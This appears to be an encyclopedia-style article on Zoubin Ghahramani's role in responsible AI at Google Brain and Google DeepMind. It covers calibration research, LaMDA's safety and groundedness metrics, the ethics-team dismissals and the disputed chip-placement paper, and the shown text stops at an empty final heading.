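# Zoubin Ghahramani on responsible AI at Google Brain and Google DeepMind

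## Up to spring 2021: Ghahramani's work, Google Brain and the AI Principles

Zoubin Ghahramani is a British-Iranian researcher in machine learning, in which programs improve by learning from data. According to his University of Cambridge profile page, he is Professor of Information Engineering at Cambridge and Vice President of Research at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. From 2021 until April 2023 he led Google Brain, the company's deep learning research group, which Google then merged with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. In these roles he has spoken for Google about responsible AI, the company's name for its work on bias, safety, privacy and accountability in AI systems, and about its AI Principles, the rules it published in 2018. He led research, while other executives ran the responsible AI teams under an arrangement Google made a few months after he arrived, during a dispute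 with its own ethics researchers.

Ghahramani was born in Moscow in 1970. According to the biography he wrote for the University of Cambridge while at Uber, he grew up in the Soviet Union, Iran and Spain, earned degrees in cognitive science and computer science from the University of Pennsylvania, and received a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from MIT in 1995. He then worked in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, and taught at University College London before moving to Cambridge, where he led a machine learning group of about 30 people. He was the first Cambridge director of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, and deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is led by Cambridge and studies what AI will mean for society. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 2015.

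In 2014 Ghahramani co-founded the start-up Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought two years later, and he rose to become Uber's chief scientist. In May 2020 Uber, short of money in the pandemic, decided to wind down its AI laboratory. *Ex-Uber AI Chief Scientist Zoubin Ghahramani Joins Google Brain Leadership Team* (Yuan, 2020) reported his move that September. Google had already given him $750,000 in 2013 for a research project at Cambridge.

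### Uncertainty and calibration

Ghahramani set out the idea behind most of his research in a 2015 review for the journal *Nature*, *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*. A learning system, on this view, should represent its own uncertainty, both about which model of the world is right and about each prediction it makes. It starts with a probability for every explanation it can entertain. When data arrive it revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

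P(explanation | data) = P(data | explanation) × P(explanation) / P(data)

The system raises the weight of explanations that made the data likely and lowers the weight of the others. It then predicts by taking a weighted average over all the explanations instead of relying only on the best one.

Suppose, for example, that a treatment worked for 4 out of 5 patients in one clinic and 400 out of 500 in another. A program that reports only the success rate gives 80% in both cases. A probabilistic program that began by treating every success rate as equally likely would put the true rate, with 95% probability, between about 36% and 96% for the first clinic and between about 76% and 83% for the second. A doctor given the 80% figure would want to know which range applied.

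Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. A system that answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each answer is well calibrated if about 90 of the answers are right. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and a user who trusts the stated figure will expect 10 errors when there are 40. Better calibration does not necessarily mean fewer errors. If the system had given the same answers 60% confidence, it would have been perfectly calibrated and still made 40 mistakes, but the user would have known to check. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a flat 60% on every answer does not help the user tell good answers from bad. A more useful system might give 95% confidence to 40 answers, of which 38 are right, and 37% to the other 60, of which 22 are right. The total is still 60 right answers, but the user can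 tell which ones most need checking.

Ghahramani himself drew the link to trust in an interview for *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Cambridge feature from late 2016. He said of machines that make decisions, "when they are unsure, we want them to tell us." By then his group had built the Automatic Statistician, a Google-funded project that searches a dataset for patterns and writes a readable report on what it found and how certain the findings are. In the same feature, his colleague Adrian Weller said that people often use learning systems in conditions unlike those of their training, a problem that a confidence score does not remove. He wanted systems to detect such a change, raise an alert and perhaps switch to a safer mode. For example, a driverless car might hand over to a human driver on a foggy night in heavy traffic.

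He kept to this line of work at Google. His Google Research profile lists among his papers Plex, a 2022 study of reliability in large pretrained models. Plex counts a model as reliable only if it predicts well and also performs consistently on tasks such as declining to answer when unsure, recognising inputs that fit none of its known categories and coping with data unlike its training set. The study used 11 types of task over 36 image and language datasets. This is safety in a fairly narrow sense, since it concerns whether a person can rely on a model's answers, not whether anyone should build the model or who should have access to it.

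### What he said about AI's long-term risks

Before Ghahramani joined Google, most of his recorded remarks on where AI was heading came through the Leverhulme Centre, which Cambridge announced in December 2015 with a £10 million grant (University of Cambridge, *The future of intelligence*). In a prepared statement for the launch, he said that machines had reached near-human ability at many cognitive tasks and that "We need to understand where this is all leading" (University of Cambridge, 2015). He added that research in machine intelligence should continue to benefit humanity, and that philosophers and social scientists should help guide it. A year later, in the University of Cambridge feature, he spoke of technology that helps people rather than replacing them, and of studying both "the concerns and the benefits to society".

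Ghahramani's statements are milder than those of Stephen Hawking, who said at the centre's opening in October 2016 that AI could eradicate poverty and disease or hasten the end of civilisation. In them, Ghahramani neither predicts catastrophe nor argues that such fears are mistaken. The statements come from publicity for a centre he helped to run, so they are unlikely to give a full account of his views.

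It is unconfirmed whether Ghahramani signed either of two 2015 open letters from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". The institute names only a small selection of the letter's more than 8,000 signatories, including Hinton, Weller and all three founders of DeepMind but not Ghahramani. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) asked for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control" that select and attack targets without human intervention. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, which reprints the letter, names only 12 of the 2,274 AI and robotics researchers who had signed by then, and Ghahramani is not among them.

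### The 2018 AI Principles

Weapons were also what pushed Google into writing rules. In the spring of 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract under which Google's technology helped the US Defense Department to analyse drone footage. In June the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the AI Principles. Ghahramani was then at Uber and had no known part in them. They set seven objectives for Google's AI applications:

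1. Be socially beneficial. Google would go ahead where it judged that the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.
2. Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, particularly over characteristics such as race, gender or income.
3. Be built and tested for safety, with monitoring after release in appropriate cases.
4. Be accountable to people, through feedback, explanation and appeal.
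5. Incorporate privacy design principles, such as notice and consent.
6. Uphold high standards of scientific excellence, which the text tied to open inquiry, rigour and integrity.
7. Be made available for uses that accord with the principles, so that Google would try to limit harmful or abusive ones.

Google also named four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm; weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people; surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms; and technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

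How much these promises bound Google depended on how they were interpreted, and the principles gave no outside body the power to overrule Google's interpretation. The rule on overall harm allowed an exception where Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The rule on weapons was firmer, though Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. All four exclusions remained in place throughout Ghahramani's time as head of Brain. Google rewrote the document in 2025.

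### The dispute over Google's ethics researchers

Google faced the hardest test of its objectives on bias and scientific excellence inside Brain. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, had founded Google's Ethical AI team there in 2017. Google then recruited Timnit Gebru, whose best-known research had shown that facial recognition works less well on Black people than on white people, and the two led the team together. BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* quotes team member Alex Hanna as saying the team existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because Google was feeling "particularly magnanimous".

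In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text by predicting it. One concern was that developers who gather text from all over the internet also gather racist and sexist language. Google already used such models in its search engine, and six months later it announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation. According to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021), Google manager Megan Kacholia met Gebru in November 2020 and demanded that she retract the paper. Google would also have accepted the removal of its employees' names.

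Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for the future. Otherwise she would leave once she had made sure that her team could cope. She also wrote to a mailing list for women in Brain, accusing the company of silencing marginalised voices. Her employment ended in early December. Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research" on recent improvements. Gebru says Google fired her by email to suppress her criticism of its products and of its efforts to make its workforce more diverse. Both sides agree that she had offered to leave on certain terms, but they dispute whether that offer allowed Google to end her employment when it chose.

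Mitchell had run software through company email to look for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, and in January 2021 Google locked her out of its network. It dismissed her on 19 February. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reported Google's finding that she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's dismissal, according to Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*. On the day of her dismissal, Pichai sent staff an email in which the head of the research division admitted that the company should have handled Gebru's case "with more sensitivity".

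The damage spread beyond the team. Two engineers resigned over the treatment of Gebru, according to Silicon Republic (2021), and Luke Stark, an AI ethics scholar in Canada, turned down a $60,000 Google research award. Some researchers pledged not to review papers from Google Research until it changed. VentureBeat's *Google's new AI ethics lead calls for more diplomatic conversation* also cites a Reuters report that Google had asked its researchers to strike a positive tone on sensitive topics. If so, the request is hard to reconcile with the promise of open inquiry in Google's AI Principles.

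Ghahramani was already among Brain's leaders during these months, but the reports by Reuters, Bloomberg and Fortune do not mention him. They identify the managers involved as Dean, Kacholia and Samy Bengio, the research manager to whom Gebru and Mitchell reported.

### The division of duties in 2021

On 18 February 2021, the day before Mitchell's dismissal, Google put its responsible AI work under one executive, Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune. Croak took over the Ethical AI team and the company's other fairness teams, ten in all by Silicon Republic's count, and reported to Dean. Kacholia no longer oversaw these researchers. Croak's new centre was to assess AI systems that Google was designing or already using and to reduce the harm they might do. She told staff that the work needed managers who could give it their full attention,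 since it had been only a small part of what Bengio supported. One member of the Ethical AI team complained of being among "the last to know about a massive reorganisation", according to Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research*.

Bengio resigned on 6 April, after about 14 years at Google. In December he had written on Facebook that he was stunned that Gebru, whom he managed, had been removed without anyone consulting him. In his farewell email he mentioned only "other exciting opportunities", but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the firings had influenced him. The evidence does not support treating Ghahramani as his replacement. Bengio managed some of Brain's researchers and reported to Kacholia, so he did not head the group, and the reports of his departure name no successor.

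Ghahramani became a vice president and the head of Brain in 2021, but the month is uncertain. An undated set of Google press biographies, *Speaker bios headshots*, still calls him a "Senior Research Director in Google Brain". Croak's entry in the same set appears to date from the second half of 2021, but Google may have written the entries at different times. Brain belonged to Google Research, which Dean ran, so Ghahramani probably reported to Dean, directly or through a deputy. After the merger, he reported to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a research leader from the DeepMind side, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of April 2023.

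Croak's centre was therefore separate from Brain within Google Research, and Ghahramani did not run it. The Ethical AI team, which had been part of Brain when he arrived, had moved under Croak. DeepMind had its own safety researchers and remained a separate organisation until 2023. In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics staff to 200 and increase their funding, but she gave no timetable. She, rather than Ghahramani, was responsible for keeping these promises. A year later, former members of the team told Tech Brew that they had seen little progress on staffing or funding (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022).

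## 2021 to early 2023: language models at Google Brain

Google announced LaMDA, its conversational language model, at its I/O developer conference in May 2021, three months after it dismissed Mitchell. Ghahramani and Eli Collins, a vice president of product management, signed the company's blog post on the model, *LaMDA*. The Verge's *Google made AI language the centerpiece of I/O* and BigDATAwire (2021) both give Ghahramani's title as senior research director, so he probably became a vice president later that year.

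### The LaMDA post and Emily Bender's reply

Most of the post is about LaMDA's ability to hold open-ended conversations. Under the heading "Responsibility first", Collins and Ghahramani wrote that the most important question about any Google technology was whether it adhered to the AI Principles. They warned that a model trained on language could learn biases, mirror hateful speech or repeat misleading information, and that even a model trained on carefully vetted text could be misused. They called minimising such risks "our highest priority" in creating technologies like LaMDA.

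Collins and Ghahramani named fairly general safeguards. Google built and gave away tools for researchers to analyse models and training data. It had "scrutinized LaMDA at every step of its development" and would keep doing so as it added conversation to its products. It was also looking for ways to make LaMDA's answers correct as well as compelling. They gave no test results and did not explain who had scrutinised the model or what finding would have held back a product.

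Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, had written the disputed paper on language models with Gebru and Mitchell. She told The Verge that, given the post and the history, she did "not have confidence that Google is actually being careful" about the risks the paper raised. She argued that if Google had really been tackling those risks, it had deprived itself of the expertise it needed by dismissing Gebru and Mitchell. Google disputes that account of the departures. Bender criticized the company and did not accuse Ghahramani of any part in the dismissals.

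Bender also complained that the post mentioned vetting the training text but gave no detail of how Google did it. She wanted to know about "the vetting process (or lack thereof)". Google partly answered her eight months later.

### How Google made LaMDA safer

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, January 2022) describes the model's training data and safety work. The data totalled 1.56 trillion words, half of it dialogue from public forums and the rest from Wikipedia, programming sites and other web pages. The researchers acknowledged that this text contained both safe and unsafe examples, so Google relied heavily on correcting the model after its initial training. Croak is an author of the paper. Ghahramani is not, but he is thanked for his help, along with dozens of other colleagues. The references on bias include the paper by Bender and Gebru.

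The researchers scored LaMDA separately for quality, safety and groundedness. Quality was the average of three ratings: whether a reply made sense, whether it was specific to the conversation and whether it was interesting. Safety was the share of replies that broke none of a list of rules, which the researchers derived from the AI Principles' objectives on harm and unfair bias. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in *LaMDA*, a Google Research post on the same work, give slurs, hateful stereotypes and gory content as examples of what the rules excluded. Groundedness is the degree to which a model's factual statements are supported by known sources, and the researchers measured it as:

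groundedness = replies whose claims about the world a reliable source supports / all replies that make claims about the world

A reply such as "That's a great idea" makes no such claim and does not count either way.

Separate scores matter because a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a witty, relevant reply may be offensive or false.

To improve the scores, Google fine-tuned LaMDA by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. For safety, paid raters held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some were ordinary chats, some touched on sensitive topics, and in others the raters tried to provoke the model into breaking the rules. Other raters then marked each reply, and Google trained LaMDA to predict their marks, so the same model could both write and rate replies.

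When a user typed something, LaMDA generated several candidate replies and estimated how likely each was to be safe. It discarded those below a set threshold and ranked the rest by this formula, in which P is the estimated probability that a rater would approve:

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The user saw only the top reply. The safety filter came first and removed an unsafe candidate however interesting it was, provided that the model had classified it as unsafe.

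To improve groundedness, Google connected LaMDA to a search system, a calculator and a translator. It then trained the model to imitate raters who looked up the claims in LaMDA's replies and rewrote the replies where necessary. In one conversation, LaMDA drafted a reply saying that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although Miró's career was over by the time she held her first solo exhibitions. The model ran two searches, found no support for the claim and replaced it with a statement that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, linking to the source.

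Thoppilan and colleagues tested models of different sizes, counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The figures are percentages:

| Score | 2 billion parameters, before fine-tuning | 137 billion, before fine-tuning | 2 billion, after fine-tuning | 137 billion, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 76.6 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 92.3 |
| Specificity | 46.5 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 79.0 |
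| Interestingness | 10.8 | 15.8 | 23.4 | 25.7 |
| Safety | 84.8 | 88.0 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Groundedness | 45.0 | 57.9 | 53.0 | 73.2 |

They concluded that size alone improved quality but did not improve safety much. The two gains were closer than that suggests, since without fine-tuning the largest model beat the smallest by 4.0 points on average quality and by 3.2 on safety. The effect of fine-tuning is much clearer, as the smallest model, once fine-tuned, was safer than an untuned model nearly 70 times its size. But size alone added 12.9 points to groundedness, perhaps because larger models can memorise more uncommon facts, and the small fine-tuned model was still less grounded than the large untuned one.

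The safety test consisted of 1,458 provocative exchanges. Fine-tuning cut the largest model's unsafe replies in the test from about 175 to about 70. More than a quarter of its replies with factual claims still lacked support, and replies that included a link could still be wrong. When asked how many apples remain if someone with 184,624 gives away 18,371, LaMDA cited a web page and answered 6 instead of 166,253.

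These results are for a 2022 model that later systems have long since overtaken. The researchers acknowledged limits in their method. Most of the people who attacked the model found common faults rather than the rare ones that might be more serious. The rules reflected American society, and a single safety score could not separate mild offence from grave harm or detect slow effects such as a user's growing dependence on the system.

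### Ghahramani's post of May 2022

Ghahramani gave his fullest public statement on the AI Principles in *Understanding the world through language*, a signed company post of 11 May 2022. Google must have updated the byline since then, because it now reads "Vice President, Google DeepMind", but he still led Brain when the post appeared.

Like the LaMDA post, this one is mainly about products and research, including translation for 24 more languages. One paragraph towards the end deals with responsible development. Ghahramani described the AI Principles as guidelines for avoiding bias, testing thoroughly for safety, building in privacy from the start and keeping technology "accountable to people". He then set out what Google was doing:

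- It was paying for research in several disciplines on the kinds of harm that language models can do, and for methods of bringing in a diversity of perspectives.
- It built and used tools to show how particular words affect a prediction, to trace an error back to the training data and to measure correlations within a model.
- It tested models rigorously before and after any product deployment.

Tools of this kind can help developers find both a fault and its cause. For example, if a model keeps assuming that nurses are women, developers who trace the error to particular training texts may be able to remove or balance them. Ghahramani gave no figures and no example of Google doing this. He wrote that LaMDA had improved in quality, safety and groundedness, the three measures in the January paper.

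His summary covers four of the seven objectives: bias, safety, privacy and accountability. It leaves out social benefit, scientific excellence and limiting harmful uses, as well as the four kinds of application that Google had promised not to pursue. An omission from a single sentence may mean little, and Google's promises remained in force. Still, the summary covers how to build a system well but omits the rules on whether to build it at all.

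### Plex and the meaning of reliability

In July 2022 Ghahramani returned to his own subject with *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which he wrote with 25 co-authors. *Plex* defines reliability as a model's ability to work consistently across real-world settings. A reliable model should handle uncertainty, for which the paper cites Ghahramani's 2015 review, cope with unfamiliar situations, and adapt quickly to new data. It should do all this at the same time, without special adjustment for each task.

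They built two systems, one for images and one for text, by adding to large models that Google had already trained. One addition was a computationally efficient ensemble, in which several slightly different versions of a model share most of their parameters and pool their predictions. Disagreement among the versions is a reason to be less confident in the result. Another addition, for text, changed the model's last layer so that its uncertainty rose for inputs far from its training data.

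The paper covers 10 types of task and 40 datasets. One test of declining to answer passed the system's least confident predictions to a simulated human expert and measured their combined accuracy. A test of unfamiliar categories might show a coyote to a system trained only on dogs. Some of the other tasks tested calibration, and some tested how well the system learned from as few as one example per category.

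Plex set new records on many of the datasets. For images similar to the training data, it roughly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which was already below 2.5 percentage points. For text, it cut the gap by about 3 points on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Larger models were more reliable overall, but for text the choice of method affected uncertainty more than size did, and a medium-sized Plex model did better on average than a large model without the additions.

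This agrees in part with LaMDA's safety results, in which the right training could also help more than a larger model. But Plex's language tasks had fixed sets of possible answers, such as whether a comment was toxic or what a customer wanted, while LaMDA wrote free text. A well-calibrated classifier does not show how to make a chatbot express uncertainty about a single claim within a paragraph.

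### Staged release through AI Test Kitchen

Ghahramani's May 2022 post also announced that the public would be able to try LaMDA 2, a new version of the model, in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which Google would open "to small groups of people gradually". This is staged release, in which a company widens access to a model as it finds and fixes faults. Thousands of Google employees tried the app first, according to Quartz, and Google planned to invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers next. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported that in August Google began admitting small groups of US users who had asked for access.

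When the AI Test Kitchen app reached Australia in October 2022, it limited users to three demonstrations of LaMDA, which Chung (2022) described in *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen*. In one, LaMDA described an imagined place; in another, it broke a goal into smaller tasks; and in the third, it talked only about dogs. Google's testers had found that the model could still stereotype people by gender or cultural background, and that it sometimes failed to respond because it could not tell harmless uses of a term from hostile ones. Google added guardrails, including filters for banned words and methods of keeping the conversation on topic. Users could mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Chung wrote that these protections had minimised the risk but not eliminated it.

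Quartz quoted Deborah Raji, a researcher who specialises in auditing AI systems, as objecting that such tight control would give outsiders "a skewed understanding of how the system works". A chatbot that discusses only dogs is less likely to do harm, but testing it reveals little about how the same model would answer questions on medicine or politics.

At an event in New York on 2 November 2022, Google announced that it would add a limited version of its image generator, Imagen, to the app. Ghahramani spoke there about a plan for a model covering 1,000 languages, according to VentureBeat. Croak, rather than Ghahramani, presented the work on responsible AI. She said she did not want the AI Principles "to just be words on paper", according to Gizmodo's *Google Tries to Course Correct on Responsbile AI*.

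Ghahramani defended Google's caution in an interview with the Associated Press that month, speaking more directly than in any of his company posts. He in effect asked himself whether Google wanted people to be able to produce material en masse without any controls, and answered "no, not at this stage". He did not think it would be "responsible for us to be the people driving that". He playfully admitted that the excitement over rivals' products was a little annoying, since Google had developed much of the technology, but added, "We're not in this to get the 'likes' and the clicks".

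Ghahramani made these remarks four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they were not a response to it. O'Brien (2023) published them the following February in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT*.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022, and millions of people tried it. Google at first defended its slower approach. In December Dean said that the company was "moving more conservatively than a small startup" to protect its reputation, according to BGR. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* also reported that the company worried its chatbot would give plausible but wrong answers. Google had commercial as well as ethical reasons for caution, since its main business depended on people trusting its search results.

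But Google was already changing course. Pichai declared a "code red" and reassigned staff from research, trust and safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. By January 2023 Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, as well as a search engine with chatbot features. It set different standards for them in an internal presentation, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. Google prioritized accuracy and safety for the search chatbot. For other products it had "a lower bar", and would try to curb toxic, dangerous or misleading output rather than prevent it.

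Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Shorter reviews are not necessarily worse, and the company still used staged release, with a third version of AI Test Kitchen planned for May. Even so, the plans fit poorly with Ghahramani's account of rigorous testing before deployment and his remark that Google was not competing for attention. The reports name Pichai, Dean and the company's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, among the executives involved, but not Ghahramani.

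Google also became less open about its research. In his November interview, Ghahramani had pointed to the company's record of publishing work that others could build on. According to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, researchers working on language models found it harder to get papers approved after the code red, and some needed repeated reviews with senior staff.

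## 2022 to 2026: two disputed papers and the standard of scientific excellence

In its AI Principles, Google promised "high standards of scientific excellence", and in 2022 a dispute over chip design publicly tested that promise. Researchers in Google Brain had reported in *Nature* in June 2021 that a learning program could lay out parts of a computer chip as well as human experts or better. Other Google employees wrote a paper disputing this, but Google refused to publish it and fired the manager who led their work. Ghahramani defended the original research. Two years later he defended another *Nature* paper, on new crystals, against critics outside the company.

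### The chip design method and its older rival

A chip has some large components, such as blocks of memory, and a far greater number of small ones. Designers call the large ones macros, and their positions affect how fast the finished chip runs and how much power it uses. There are too many possible layouts to check them all, and measuring even one properly means working out its wiring, which is slow. Programs therefore compare layouts by a quicker estimate, in which lower is better:

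cost = wire length + a × congestion + b × density

Congestion reflects how many wires compete for the same space, density reflects how tightly the components are packed, and a and b set the weight of each.

Google's method used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. The program divides the chip into a grid and places the macros one at a time. Conventional software then positions the small components in clusters. The program's reward is the negative of the cost, so over many attempts it comes to favour choices that lead to low-cost layouts. It can also practise on other designs first, which is called pre-training. For the main results in *Nature*, Google pre-trained the program for 48 hours on 20 sections of chips.

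Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, needs no practice. It starts with any layout and tries small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and sometimes keeps one that raises it, with this probability:

P(keep) = e^(−rise in cost / temperature)

The temperature is a number that the program gradually reduces. At a temperature of 2, the program keeps a change that adds 1 to the cost about 61% of the time. At 0.2, it does so less than 1% of the time. So the program can escape early on from a mediocre layout that no single change would improve, and later settle on a good one.

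The *Nature* paper, led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, reported that its method produced chip layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts on power, speed and area. It also reported better results than simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic layout program. Patrick Madden, a chip design researcher at Binghamton University, objected that the paper lacked a good comparison on standard public tests, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022). Google replied that comparing the method with a human was more relevant.

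### "Stronger Baselines" and the firing of Satrajit Chatterjee

Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager in Google's research division, had the job of assessing whether Google could sell the method. He and several colleagues, some of them outside Google, wrote a paper called "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement". Chatterjee (2023), in *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*, quotes its two main findings:

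- RePlAce produced layouts with 26% better wire length than Google's method while using about 100,000 times less computation.
- Simulated annealing running for six hours beat Google's method even after the latter had trained for 48 hours on the same chip sections and for a further six on each one.

The second finding, if correct, is especially damaging because it means the learning program had an advantage it would not have on a new design.

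Google refused to publish the paper in March 2022 and fired Chatterjee soon afterwards. It said it had dismissed him "with cause" but would not give the cause, according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row* (2022). Goldie said he had spread misinformation about her and Mirhoseini for years, which his lawyer denied. Chatterjee alleges that Google punished him for reporting suspected fraud. His complaint dates the firing to 23 May 2022, which must be a mistake because he had filed the lawsuit on 6 May.

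By Chatterjee's account, managers had disagreed about him. He alleges that Eli Collins, who co-signed the LaMDA post with Ghahramani, described him in 2020 as "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling the work to a business partner. The following April, Collins delivered a written warning that accused him of making fraud claims without credible grounds. In a February 2022 email to the review committee, Chatterjee argued that blocking the rebuttal while the *Nature* paper stood could breach the promises of accountability and scientific excellence in Google's AI Principles.

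### Ghahramani's two statements

Someone leaked "Stronger Baselines" online in the spring of 2022. Ghahramani responded on Twitter on 7 April that Google stood by the *Nature* work, which had been "independently replicated, open-sourced, and used in production at Google".

He made the second statement to The New York Times, which reported the firing on 2 May. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google researchers fired after questioning AI*, he said Google had "thoroughly vetted" the original paper and stood by its peer-reviewed results. He added that Google had "rigorously investigated" the rebuttal's technical claims and that the rebuttal "did not meet our standards for publication".

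Ghahramani was hardly neutral, since he led the group that had produced the *Nature* paper. Jeff Dean, one of its authors, was his superior and, according to Chatterjee's complaint, his direct manager. But Ghahramani's statements do not show that he took part in the review of "Stronger Baselines" or in the dismissal, and Chatterjee does not accuse him of either. In the complaint, Chatterjee mentions him only in connection with the tweet. He calls it "brazenly false" and alleges that Ghahramani posted it to reassure shareholders and business partners.

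Each part of the tweet has some support:

- **Independently replicated.** Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, state that another team at Google reproduced the results while preparing the code for release. That team was independent of the paper's authors but not of the company, a distinction that Ghahramani did not make. Most readers would probably have taken his words to mean an outside laboratory.
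- **Open-sourced.** Google published code in January 2022. Cheng and colleagues found that two important parts, the software that positions the small components and the calculation of the cost, were available only in a form that outsiders could run but not read. The main results also came from Google's own chip designs, which it did not release. Goldie and her co-authors maintain that the published code is enough to reproduce the method.
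- **Used in production.** By the time of the tweet, Google had sent two generations of its AI chips to be manufactured with 25 of the program's layouts between them, according to Goldie and colleagues. It later used 25 more in a third generation and seven in a general-purpose processor.

The last claim is the strongest. It is good evidence that the layouts worked, because Google had little reason to put bad ones into chips its business depended on. But production use does not show that the program did better than simulated annealing or a commercial tool would have done on the same chips, which was the point in dispute.

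### Later tests of the chip design method

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and their colleagues at the University of California San Diego ran the main outside test, for which they rebuilt the missing parts of the code. In their first study, published in 2023, Google's method did not outperform the older ones.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not run the method as published. The team had skipped pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compared to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. It had used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. It had also stopped training too early and tested the method on older types of chip. These were substantial objections. In Google's own test on a public processor design called Ariane, the program needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it could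 get in six hours with pre-training.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with most of these points in mind, in a revision completed in late 2025. They used the pre-trained version that Google had released in August 2024 under the name AlphaChip, and also did their own pre-training. They raised the number of collecting processes to 256, doubled the amount of training and added more modern chip designs. They kept to eight graphics processors, citing Google's published advice that this was enough. They also pointed to a note in the code release from January 2022, where Google reported that training from scratch on Ariane gave results as good as the paper's pre-trained ones or better.

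Simulated annealing and human experts still outperformed AlphaChip overall, and annealing used far less computing power. On three public designs, AlphaChip's best layout needed about 17% more wire than annealing's on the first and 15% more on the second, but 3% less on the third. A commercial program beat AlphaChip on all three.

The San Diego team had also improved its version of annealing, so these results do not show exactly how the two methods compared in 2021. The team also could not test the *Nature* paper's main results directly, because Google has not released the chip designs behind them. A program pre-trained on many of Google's chips may do better on the next one than AlphaChip did on public designs. Google could settle much of the question by publishing results on standard tests, as Madden and others have asked since 2022.

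### Nature's inquiry and Markov's critique

In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper warning that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. It also retracted Kahng's accompanying commentary after new information about Google's methods changed his assessment.

The inquiry ended in Google's favour. According to Goldie and colleagues, *Nature* concluded in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September it removed the note and published an addendum, in which the researchers supplied details of the method whose absence critics had noted. One of these details concerned their use of an initial layout from an earlier stage of the design process. They later reported a test in which removing that layout did no harm.

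The outcome counts against the charge of fraud and supports Ghahramani's decision to stand by the paper. It is weaker evidence that the method beats its rivals, because *Nature* had its own reputation at stake and the addendum did not supply all the data an outside laboratory would need to repeat the original experiments.

Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, took the opposite view in *Communications of the ACM* in late 2024. He compared the *Nature* paper with "Stronger Baselines" and the first San Diego study, and accused its authors of selective reporting and other questionable practices. His article contained no new experiments. Goldie and colleagues replied that he had co-written "Stronger Baselines" without disclosing it and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing chip design software. The publisher has since attached an expression of concern about the article's disclosures,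 and its investigation was still open in 2026. Kahng, who helped create RePlAce, also had an interest, but he and his colleagues published their data and scripts so others can check their results.

Ghahramani's claim that the rebuttal fell short of Google's standards is harder to assess. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google review as finding that the experiments did not support the draft's conclusions. They had also given the committee short scripts. They say these produced much better results for their method than the draft reported, and beat the draft's version of annealing. Chatterjee alleges that in 2021 a member of their own team reproduced an earlier internal comparison in which annealing matched the learning program on most designs and beat it on crowded ones. The San Diego results make the draft's general conclusion more credible, but they do not show that the draft's figures were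 right or that it was ready to publish in 2022.

### The end of the lawsuit

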